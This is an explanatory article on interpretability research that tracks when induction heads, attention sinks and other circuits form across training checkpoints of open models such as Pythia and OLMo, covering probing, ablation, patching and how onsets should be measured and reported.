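# When internal structure forms in language models: tracking representations and circuits across training checkpoints

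## Checkpoints, representations and circuits

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), millions or billions of numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run it on any text, inspect its internals or disable parts of it, just as they can with the finished model. With a series of checkpoints from one training run, they can find out when a structure inside the network appears, whether it stays the same afterwards, and whether the network uses it. Only a few developers publish the checkpoints that this work depends on.

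### Training, in steps and tokens

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase of training, the model predicts each token in a very large text collection from the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. One such adjustment, computed over a batch of text, is a training step.

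The number of tokens in a training step depends on the batch size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models built for research on training, all trained on the same batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. One Pythia step is therefore 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens and the last step, 143,000, after just under 300 billion. The first OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used about 4 million tokens a step (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *OLMo*), and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used about 8.4 million. Because the same step number corresponds to a different amount of training data in each suite, comparisons between suites have to use token counts.

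Many recent models go through a second phase called mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes this phase in OLMo 2. Pretraining on mostly web text takes 90 to 95% of the computation. For the remainder, the developers switch to a smaller, curated mixture of better web pages, academic papers and synthetic mathematics. They also anneal the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, by lowering it linearly to zero. Since the data and the learning rate change together, either change could cause a structure that first appears in mid-training.

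Averaging weights also makes it harder to follow them through training. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the developers ran mid-training three times on 50 billion tokens, each time in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights, so the finished model is not a checkpoint from any single run. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, which has a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens followed by a stage for handling long texts.

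Fine-tuning then trains the model further on narrower material, usually to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Typical stages are training on example requests with good answers, training on pairs of answers where one is marked as preferred, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Inside the network

Pythia, OLMo and nearly all their contemporaries are transformers. Pythia-1b, the one-billion-parameter member of its suite, has 16 layers. At each token position it keeps a vector of 2,048 numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, a Pythia layer computes

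$$x_{\text{out}} = x + \text{Attention}(x) + \text{MLP}(x)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Walsh and colleagues give a similar additive form for OLMo 2, with a normalisation of each output before the addition. The additions matter in practice. A late layer can still pick up what an early layer contributed, and a researcher can take one contribution out of the sum while leaving the others alone.

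The attention term is the combined output of several attention heads, eight per layer in pythia-1b. Heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies a weighted mixture of information from those tokens into the stream at the current position. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. In pythia-1b it contains 8,192 neurons per layer. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. In total, pythia-1b has 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

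Activations are the values that heads, neurons and the stream take on for a particular text. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about the input, such as whether a noun is singular. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage probe. A learned weighting merges the activations of all layers into one vector per token, and a linear map turns that vector into a label, such as a part of speech. The paper also penalizes the probe's complexity, because without a penalty a probe can learn to map even random activations to the right labels. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

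A circuit is a small set of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons that together cause a given behaviour. To show that components form a circuit, researchers have to intervene on the network and measure how its output changes.

### Ablation and patching on a pair of sentences

A competent language model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". These openings are a minimal pair because they differ in a single word. The noun nearest the verb is singular in both, so copying its number gives the wrong verb for the plural subject. The model predicts the verb at "cabinet", three tokens after the subject. To predict it correctly, the model must represent the subject's number, carry it to the final position through an attention head, and use it there to raise the probability of the matching verb.

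Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured how well pythia-1b does this with a quantity they call the agreement gap. Call the singular opening the base and the plural one the source. Then

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the test set, 192 of them here. When the base sentence of a pair is plural, the two verbs change places in the formula, so a positive gap always means a preference for the verb that fits the base. The finished pythia-1b has a gap of +3.48 on the base sentences. If the logarithms are natural ones, the right verb is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical pair. On the source sentences the gap is −3.48, an equally strong preference for the other verb.

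Ablation removes a part's contribution. One can set its activation to zero, but Yao and colleagues replaced it with its average over a training set of 400 pairs. An average over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects holds no information about which one is present, while it stays within the range of values that later layers normally receive. Zero may fall outside that range and do damage that has nothing to do with grammar. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears:

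$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{base}}}$$

When Yao and colleagues ablated a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, the gap fell from +3.48 to +0.76. The circuit's necessity is therefore (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. The model still favoured the right verb by about two to one, so parts outside the circuit also contribute.

Patching puts other information in instead of taking information out. The researcher runs the model on the source sentence, records the circuit's activations, then runs the base sentence with those recorded values in place of the circuit's own. The model now receives "The key to the cabinet" while the circuit behaves as if the subject were "keys". Sufficiency is the share of the distance between the two sentences that the output travels:

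$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{source}}}$$

Patching 18 neurons and one attention head changed the gap to −2.29, which means the model preferred "are" after a singular subject by roughly ten to one. The sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

Necessity and sufficiency are measured on different scales. Full necessity means that the model no longer prefers either verb, while full sufficiency means that its preference has completely reversed, which is twice as large a change. The scores also shouldn't always be judged against 100%. When Yao and colleagues intervened on the entire region of the network from which they had selected the circuit, they got a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, so the small circuit looks nearly complete by comparison.

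Low necessity is harder to interpret than high necessity. If two heads perform the same function, ablating either one alone may barely reduce performance, even though both contribute. For example, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott's essay *How a model got its weights* describes ablating the attention heads that help Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb"). The ablations reduced performance but did not eliminate it, especially in the larger models, where other heads could do similar work.

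Both formulas also divide by the gap, $G_{\text{base}}$, which is close to zero at early checkpoints, where the model does not yet prefer the right verb. Small fluctuations can then produce any percentage. Because the gap is an average, it can also hide errors. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, pythia-1b's gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48 while its accuracy on the same task fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. A study that applies these measures across checkpoints must therefore report how well the model performs the task at each one.

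### The open checkpoint suites

How precisely we can date a structure's formation depends on which checkpoints exist. Pythia has 154 for each model: one at step 0, before any training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from there to the end. The early checkpoints fill a gap in an earlier release, which had 142 evenly spaced ones. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) used that earlier release, in which the distribution of the MLP weights changed shape within the first few thousand steps, a period covered by only a handful of checkpoints. Even the full set is too sparse to follow some changes closely. Subject-verb agreement goes from nearly absent at step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) to nearly perfect at step 2,000 (4.2 billion), and the only checkpoint between them is at step 1,000 (2.1 billion).

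Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on the same data in the same order and published tools that reconstruct each batch, so researchers can list exactly what text a model saw between two checkpoints. Where the checkpoints are evenly spaced, that list contains about a million sequences, so it narrows down the cause of a change but doesn't identify it.

The original release has only one run per model and dataset, so a finding may be an accident of the random starting weights. The PolyPythias address this by adding nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on the same schedule, for about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new run has its own random seed, which sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either the weights or the data order. The suite has no repeated runs above 410 million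 parameters, so it cannot show whether a finding in a larger model is typical or accidental.

The OLMo models are bigger and train for much longer, but their early checkpoints are sparser. Groeneveld and colleagues released hundreds of checkpoints for OLMo 1. For OLMo 2, Ai2 announces checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, though the actual spacing varies by model. The earliest checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter version comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter version. The first of these appear to be 10,000 steps apart. Ai2 later released a separate set of 37 early checkpoints for this version, from step 0 to step 36,000, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used all of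 them. They come from a second run with the same starting weights, and Ai2 warns in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* that the results may differ slightly from the original run.

| Suite | First checkpoint after step 0 | Gap that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | step 1 (2 million tokens) | doubling to step 512, then 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
| OLMo 1 | step 1,000 (4 billion tokens) | 1,000 steps (4 billion tokens) |
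| OLMo 2 1B, main release | step 10,000 (21 billion tokens) | 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens) in early training |
| OLMo 2 1B, early set | step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens), up to step 36,000 |

These gaps limit which questions researchers can answer with a suite. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. They form somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note that the first OLMo 1 checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, is probably too late to observe them forming. They judged Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints, and for most of their experiments they trained their own small models, saving 30 checkpoints in the first billion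 tokens. The early OLMo 2 set is only slightly better than OLMo 1 for this purpose, because just one of its checkpoints after step 0 falls within the range where induction heads form. Researchers can use it to show that induction heads are present by 2.1 billion tokens, but not whether they formed suddenly.

BLOOM, a multilingual family of models with up to 176 billion parameters, has even more widely spaced checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted eight for the model size with the fewest. Eight checkpoints may be enough to show that a structure exists halfway through training, but they are hardly enough to tell which of two structures formed first when they form close together, and they can make a gradual change look sudden. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, also comes with intermediate checkpoints.

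OLMo is more useful than Pythia for studying the later phases of training, which Pythia does not have. OLMo 3 has checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and the long-text stage, and the step count restarts in each, according to the naming scheme in Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B*. For fine-tuning, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* provides checkpoints from every 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Where the published series is too sparse, researchers can sometimes make a denser one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a new mid-training run of OLMo 2 1B that started from the published final pretraining checkpoint, covered all 23,852 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. This was possible because Ai2 had also published the optimiser state, the running statistics needed to resume training.

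### Why study training at all, and what it costs

Most interpretability research still examines one finished model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, June 2026), a position paper, argues that this limits what the field can explain. Researchers can analyse the final weights to find out why a model gave a certain output to a certain input, but not why it developed the behaviour, because the weights don't record when or how they changed during training. A circuit in the last checkpoint may have formed in the first billion tokens or the last billion, and it may have replaced an earlier circuit that did the same job.

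One of their cases concerns neurons that respond to a single output class. These neurons seemed like a promising way to understand how networks work, since each had an obvious meaning. Later experiments showed that they harmed performance, and a study of the training process explained this by showing that they were remnants of early training. Researchers looking only at the finished network had been unable to tell these remnants from working parts.

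The position paper also calls for a science that predicts a model's properties before training ends, corrects a run that is going wrong, and eventually designs training to produce the properties one wants. One objection is that fixes applied after training are good enough, and more practical under the pressure to release. The paper grants that such fixes are often necessary, but argues that familiar failures, such as prompts that get round a model's safety training, keep coming back because the fixes don't address their origin. The paper's larger goals are still largely unmet. By its own account, prediction is routine only for the training loss, the model's average error at guessing the next token. The narrower claim, that nobody can determine from a structure's final state when it formed, does not depend on meeting these goals.

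Checkpoints show the order in which changes happen, but not what causes them. Trott found attention heads whose changes coincided with the model's improvement at telling word senses apart, but noted that this did not prove the heads were involved. To test whether they were, he and his co-author ablated them at every checkpoint. Early in training, before the model could do the task, the ablation made no difference, as one would expect if the heads served that behaviour.

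Repeating an experiment at every checkpoint multiplies the compute it needs, and repeating it over seeds multiplies it again. At two bytes per weight, the 154 checkpoints of a single 12-billion-parameter Pythia model also take up about 3.7 terabytes of storage. Researchers therefore sample the checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers all 154 only for the 14-million-parameter Pythia, and 20 for the other sizes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also uses about 20 per model. van der Wal and colleagues evaluated task performance at 27 of the 154, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the same 27 steps. After step 3,000 these are 10,000 steps apart, so a study that uses them can date a late change only to within 21 billion tokens, ten times the interval between Pythia's saved checkpoints.

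The amount of work depends heavily on the method. Probing takes little compute. The main experiments of *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, on models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, took about six hours on Apple graphics hardware. Finding circuits takes more work. Yao and colleagues wanted the smallest number of neurons that passed a threshold at each checkpoint, but they found that an exact search required too much compute, so they estimated the number from tests at powers of two. Building the circuit of 18 neurons and one head also required manual selection and pruning, and they did this only for the final checkpoint.

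## What it means for a structure to have formed

Studies of training often give a structure a single date, such as "induction heads form at about 2 billion tokens". Such a date can refer to any of four events:

1. Information becomes readable. A probe trained on a checkpoint's activations predicts some property of the input.
2. A pattern appears. A component starts to act as theory predicts. For example, an attention head attends to the position that holds the answer.
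3. A component comes into use. Ablating or patching it changes the model's output.
4. The behaviour passes a threshold. The model gets, say, 90% of a test set right.

These events can happen far apart and not always in this order. Information can be readable before the network has learned anything, because each token starts with its own random vector, and a probe can identify the current token from that vector at step 0. A model may depend on a head whose attention matches none of the patterns researchers test for. A circuit may also work for a long time before the behaviour improves, if the rest of the network outweighs its contribution. The onset of a structure is the interval between the last checkpoint without it and the first checkpoint with it, so it depends on which event one counts as formation.

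### Induction heads

An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer to do so. In the sequence "seven glass river dog seven", the words are random, so only the repetition of "seven" can help predict the next word.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "glass" now holds two facts: this token is "glass", and the token before it was "seven".
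2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the second "seven". Like every attention head, it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and gives the most weight to the closest match. Its query encodes "seven", and its keys encode the preceding token that each position has on record. The best match is therefore "glass".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "glass" into the stream at the last position, which makes "glass" more probable as the next token.

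A one-layer model cannot do this because an attention score depends only on the information already at the two positions. Without the earlier head, the position of "glass" contains no information about "seven".

Steps 2 and 3 need separate tests. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, required both of an induction head. It must match prefixes, which means attending to the token that came next last time, and it must copy, which means making that token more probable. Researchers measure the first property on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

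$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} A_{i,\,j(i)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of positions in the repeated part, $j(i)$ is the position just after the earlier copy of token $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. A head that always puts all its attention on $j(i)$ scores 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports scores averaged over five random sequences. About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and the highest score is 0.98.

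That paper uses only the prefix-matching score, on the grounds that high scores are specific to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they made the token they attended to less probable. A study that looked only at attention would have counted them as induction heads.

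Prefix matching can also appear when copying is not rewarded. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained a model without the loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. Prefix matching weakened but did not disappear. One possible explanation in the paper is that previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, and later heads pick up what they write. The researchers also took layer 4 activations, which contained previous-token information, from a normally trained model at step 5,000 and patched them into a network with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the random network rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. The scores are low, but the results suggest that some heads are slightly biased towards prefix matching before training begins.

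Olsson and colleagues provided the classic account of when induction heads form. They followed 34 models at the AI company Anthropic and found that the heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the models became much better at using context, measured by how much more accurately they predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from below 0.15 nats (units of log-probability, with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. The training loss showed a visible bump at the same time. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

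The causal evidence is strong for small models without MLP blocks. Ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage from context at checkpoints from the start of the transition to the end of training. The researchers also modified the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token without help from another layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the advantage and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The researchers did no ablations on the large models, so the evidence there is only that the induction heads and the advantage appeared at the same time. They noted that both changes could have a common cause, such as the network first learning to combine heads across layers. The large models also had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, at doubling intervals, while the small models had one about every 50 million tokens. For the large models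 with a constant batch size, the checkpoints nearest the reported window fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside it.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token. Xu sampled ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, although the paper's limitations section gives only eight for OLMoE. Xu also tracked attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and many heads put most of that weight on the first token of the text.

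Xu screened every head on 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, then filler, then A again. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to a target position, divided by its average attention to other positions. The target is B for induction and the first token for sinks. An induction head needs a selectivity of at least 50, which is about a sixth of its attention if it spreads the remainder evenly. A sink needs at least 30. By the end of training, between 58% and 81% of all heads are sinks, so labelling each head by its strongest pattern would hide some induction heads. Xu therefore tested every head for induction, whatever other patterns it showed.

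The study also uses a signal that makes no reference to induction. For each head, Xu collected the outputs at the second A over all 2,000 sequences into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the outputs extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

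It equals 1 when all outputs lie along one direction and $n$ when they spread evenly over $n$ directions. Other authors use the same name for a slightly different formula. For the head that ends up as the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the two measures change as follows.

| Tokens seen (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
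| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The head's outputs became varied before its attention showed any sign of induction. Xu found that the participation ratio had risen by the time the induction pattern appeared in all ten final induction heads sampled across the three models. A rise in the ratio is therefore an early sign that a head is specialising, but it doesn't indicate what the head will do, because the ratio also rises in heads that become attention sinks.

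The study's main result is that induction heads and attention sinks form at different times. OLMo has three induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but half of its heads are not sinks until 264 billion, about 11 times as many. OLMoE reaches the same two thresholds at 20 and 419 billion tokens. In Pythia, three induction heads and the first 10% of sinks both appear between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and Xu had no checkpoint in between to show whether one came first.

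However, much of the gap depends on the two criteria. Xu compares the date when the model has three induction heads, about 1% of OLMo's 256 heads, with the date when sinks reach 50%. Counting from the first sink instead reverses the order in OLMo, which has a sink at 10 billion tokens, before its third induction head. OLMoE already has a sink and three induction heads at its first available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. The results do support the narrower claim that most sinks form long after the model has a working set of induction heads.

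Another measurement in the same paper narrows the date for Pythia 1B. To find how high selectivity can get by chance, Xu measured it with random target positions at five checkpoints, including step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), which is not in the main sample. At all five, 99% of the random draws were below about 2. In the same table, the highest real induction selectivity at step 1,000 is already 125. Pythia 1B therefore had at least one strong induction head by then, although the main analysis dates the first ones to about 6 billion tokens. The start of the interval is less certain, because a table of how early the final heads appear shows one of Pythia's three already over the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens, which does not fit either date.

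Xu's ablations also show that a model can use a component that lacks the expected pattern. One head in OLMoE attends from a token to the earlier copy of the same token, not to the token after that copy. Its induction selectivity never exceeds 1, so it fails the screen for induction at every checkpoint. Yet ablating it in the finished model lowers accuracy on the artificial sequences by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. This loss is large because the finished models get only about 4 to 5% of these sequences right before ablation. The head probably matters because finding the earlier copy is one way to start the induction computation, which other heads then complete.

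### A circuit that grows before the behaviour improves

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes the best-known example of a circuit that forms well before the behaviour it produces. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right, but it failed on the other pairs for thousands of epochs (passes over the training data). Then its accuracy on those pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

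The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle of 113 steps. It represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for five whole numbers $k$, which the researchers call key frequencies. It does the same for $b$ and combines the two with the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ then receives a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer the cosines differ and partly cancel. Because 113 steps make a full turn, the division by 113 needs no extra work.

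Once they knew this, Nanda and colleagues could measure the circuit at every point in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the output that comes from the five key frequencies. A low restricted loss means that the circuit is sufficient for the task. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. If the network has memorised those pairs, the excluded loss stays low. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit, so it measures whether the circuit is necessary.

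For roughly the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs, and the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. Between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on test pairs remained high. The circuit was growing, but the memorised part of the network still produced large errors on unseen pairs, which outweighed the circuit's contribution. Over the next few thousand epochs, weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks all weights, removed the memorised part. Test accuracy jumped only then, so dating the circuit by test accuracy places it some 8,000 epochs after it began to grow.

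Both measures require knowledge of the finished circuit. The researchers had to find the five frequencies in the final network before they could look for them earlier in training. They also studied a tiny model on a task with an exact mathematical solution. Nobody has an equally complete description of most language model behaviours, so researchers must rely on patterns like prefix matching, or on the behaviour alone.

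### The order of circuit parts in OLMo 2

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, had to date the parts of a more complicated circuit largely by behaviour. They studied how models learn invented labels from a prompt. Each prompt lists four short sentences, each followed by a label, then a fifth sentence for the model to label. Half of the prompts use two labels, so two sentences about food might both be labelled "foo" and two sentences of praise "bar". The other half use four different labels.

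In the finished Qwen3-4B model, certain heads detect that a label has occurred twice. Their signal makes a group of later heads, the readers, shift attention from the first token of the prompt to the labels of sentences that resemble the new one. The readers then copy those labels. When no label repeats, the readers keep attending to the first token, and the model usually gives no label. The circuit therefore has three testable functions: copying a repeated label, withholding a label when none repeats, and retrieving the label for the right class of sentence.

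Gao and Gao tested for these at six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from 21 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and at five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 42 billion to 3.9 trillion.

- Copying is present at the first checkpoint of both models. When a label repeats, a label is the most probable next token at every checkpoint. Ablating the heads that detect repetition removes the preference for the right label from the start. In the 1B model at 21 billion tokens, the margin (the log-probability of the right label minus that of the alternative) drops from +0.11 to −1.96.
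- Withholding appears in the 1B model between 315 and 839 billion tokens. At the first three checkpoints the model still gave a label to 63%, 73% and 60% of the prompts without a repeated label. At the last three it did so for 13%, 3% and 17%. The 7B model is already down to 17% at 42 billion tokens.
- Retrieval by class comes last, and only in the 7B model. On prompts without repetition, where frequency cannot help, its margin is positive by 630 billion tokens. The 1B model's margin is negative at every checkpoint.

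Gao and Gao think the circuit's dependencies require this order, since a model cannot withhold a copy before it can make one. But neither model shows the whole sequence. In the 1B model, we see withholding develop but never retrieval. In the 7B model, we see retrieval develop, but copying and withholding are already present at the first checkpoint, so we can't tell which came first.

The tests also used only thirty prompts per checkpoint. That is enough to establish the change in withholding, a drop of 47 percentage points with a standard error below 10. The retrieval result is less convincing. The 7B model's accuracy at 630 billion tokens was 67%, or 20 prompts out of 30. If chance is 50%, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The result is more credible because the margin was similar at the end of training.

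It is also uncertain whether the 1B model's missing behaviour means that it never develops the readers, as Gao and Gao conclude. The margin measures the model's answer, not the attention of individual heads, and by their own analysis each reader in a finished model contributes too little to decide an answer alone. The 1B model could have readers that are too few or too weak to change the outcome, much as the addition network had a working circuit while it still failed the test. Measuring the heads' attention at each checkpoint would settle this. Pythia-1.4B is a more extreme case. It performed at chance at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tried, so its behaviour gives no information about the order in which any parts formed.

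Even ablation results need care when compared across checkpoints, because the same kind of head can be in use at two checkpoints and have different effects at each. In the trained 1B model, ablating the heads that detect repetition made the model give a label to 73% of the prompts without a repeated label, up from 17%. The early 7B model also gave labels to these prompts more often after the ablation, but the trained 7B model and Qwen3-4B did so less often.

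### Sudden or gradual?

Researchers describe many of these onsets as abrupt. Whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on how it is measured, especially on the use of a hard threshold, the scale of the time axis, the spacing of the checkpoints, and averaging.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that scoring with a threshold can make gradual improvement look sudden. They were studying abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right 60% of the time, independently, it gets 8% of the answers right. At 80% per token it gets 33%, and at 90% it gets 59%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a long period of failure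 followed by a sharp rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many such jumps became smooth when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with measures that give partial credit.

A threshold can create a jump and averaging can hide one, as an invented example shows. The task has two possible answers, and there is a checkpoint every billion tokens. On a typical test item, the log-odds of the right answer rise by 0.5 from each checkpoint to the next. An item counts as correct when its log-odds are above zero. The log-odds of items in test set A all lie within 0.2 of the typical item's, while those in test set B are spread evenly up to 1.5 on either side.

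| Tokens (billions) | Log-odds, typical item | Probability of right answer, typical item | Accuracy on set A | Accuracy on set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.75 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | −1.25 | 22% | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | −0.75 | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 44% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | +0.25 | 56% | 100% | 58% |
| 6 | +0.75 | 68% | 100% | 75% |
| 7 | +1.25 | 78% | 100% | 92% |
| 8 | +1.75 | 85% | 100% | 100% |

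The model improves at the same steady rate throughout. On set A, its accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% between two checkpoints. On set B, its accuracy rises gradually over the whole period, even though each item still switches abruptly from wrong to right. The onset also depends on the criterion. It falls between 4 and 5 billion tokens if the criterion is an accuracy above 50%, between 6 and 7 billion if it is a probability above 75% on the typical item, and between 1 and 2 billion if it is any clear rise above the starting value.

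A hard threshold cannot explain every jump. Olsson and colleagues saw training loss and attention weights, which are both continuous, change quickly in small models with closely spaced checkpoints. But how quick a change looks depends on the length of the run. They estimate that the transition in large models comes about 1 to 2% of the way through training, so a window of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of such a run. The same window would be a quarter of the training of their small models, which saw only about 10 billion tokens.

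The choice of time axis can reverse a comparison, as Xu's sink counts show. Xu describes the spread of sinks as a gradual ramp in Pythia and a sharp transition in OLMo. In OLMo, the share of sinks rises from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. In Pythia, it rises from 11% at 6.3 billion tokens to 30% at 21 billion, 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the training data takes up the same width, OLMo's rise is about five times as steep as Pythia's between 6.3 and 21 billion tokens. Per billion tokens, Pythia's rise over the same interval is about three times as steep as OLMo's. A logarithmic axis suits questions about what share of its training a model needed, and a linear axis suits questions about how much text it needed.

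How abrupt the OLMo jump looks also depends on checkpoint spacing. The two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's training run. The sinks could have spread within a few billion tokens or steadily over the whole interval, and two checkpoints are not enough to distinguish these cases. The interval for the withholding of answers in OLMo 2 1B is even wider, at 524 billion tokens. In both cases the researchers sampled from longer series of checkpoints, so testing intermediate ones could probably narrow the interval. Wide spacing can also hide a jump, because a straight line plotted between two distant points makes any change between them look gradual. Measurements at two checkpoints also miss any structure that appears and disappears between them.

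Averaging over examples hides changes in opposite directions. Olsson and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. During the transition, their model got much better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The same induction heads cause both changes, which partly cancel in an average.

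In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra argue that such transitions are common and that the average loss hides most of them. Their method splits the change in each example's loss into contributions from different directions of movement in weight space, then groups examples whose contributions change together. In arithmetic and natural-language tasks, they found groups that corresponded to recognisable skills and improved suddenly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. Some of these groups may be spurious, because sorting examples by when they improved will produce a few apparent jumps from noise alone. A group is more convincing if its members have an identifiable feature in common and new examples with that feature improve at the same time.

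### Reporting an onset

A usable report of an onset includes the criterion, the interval and the number of seeds. For the criterion, researchers should specify which of the four events it concerns, how they measured that event, and where they put the threshold. They should give both ends of the interval in tokens. If the structure is already present at the first checkpoint, they can conclude only that it formed by then. The table restates several results in this form.

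| Model and criterion | Last checkpoint without | First checkpoint with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
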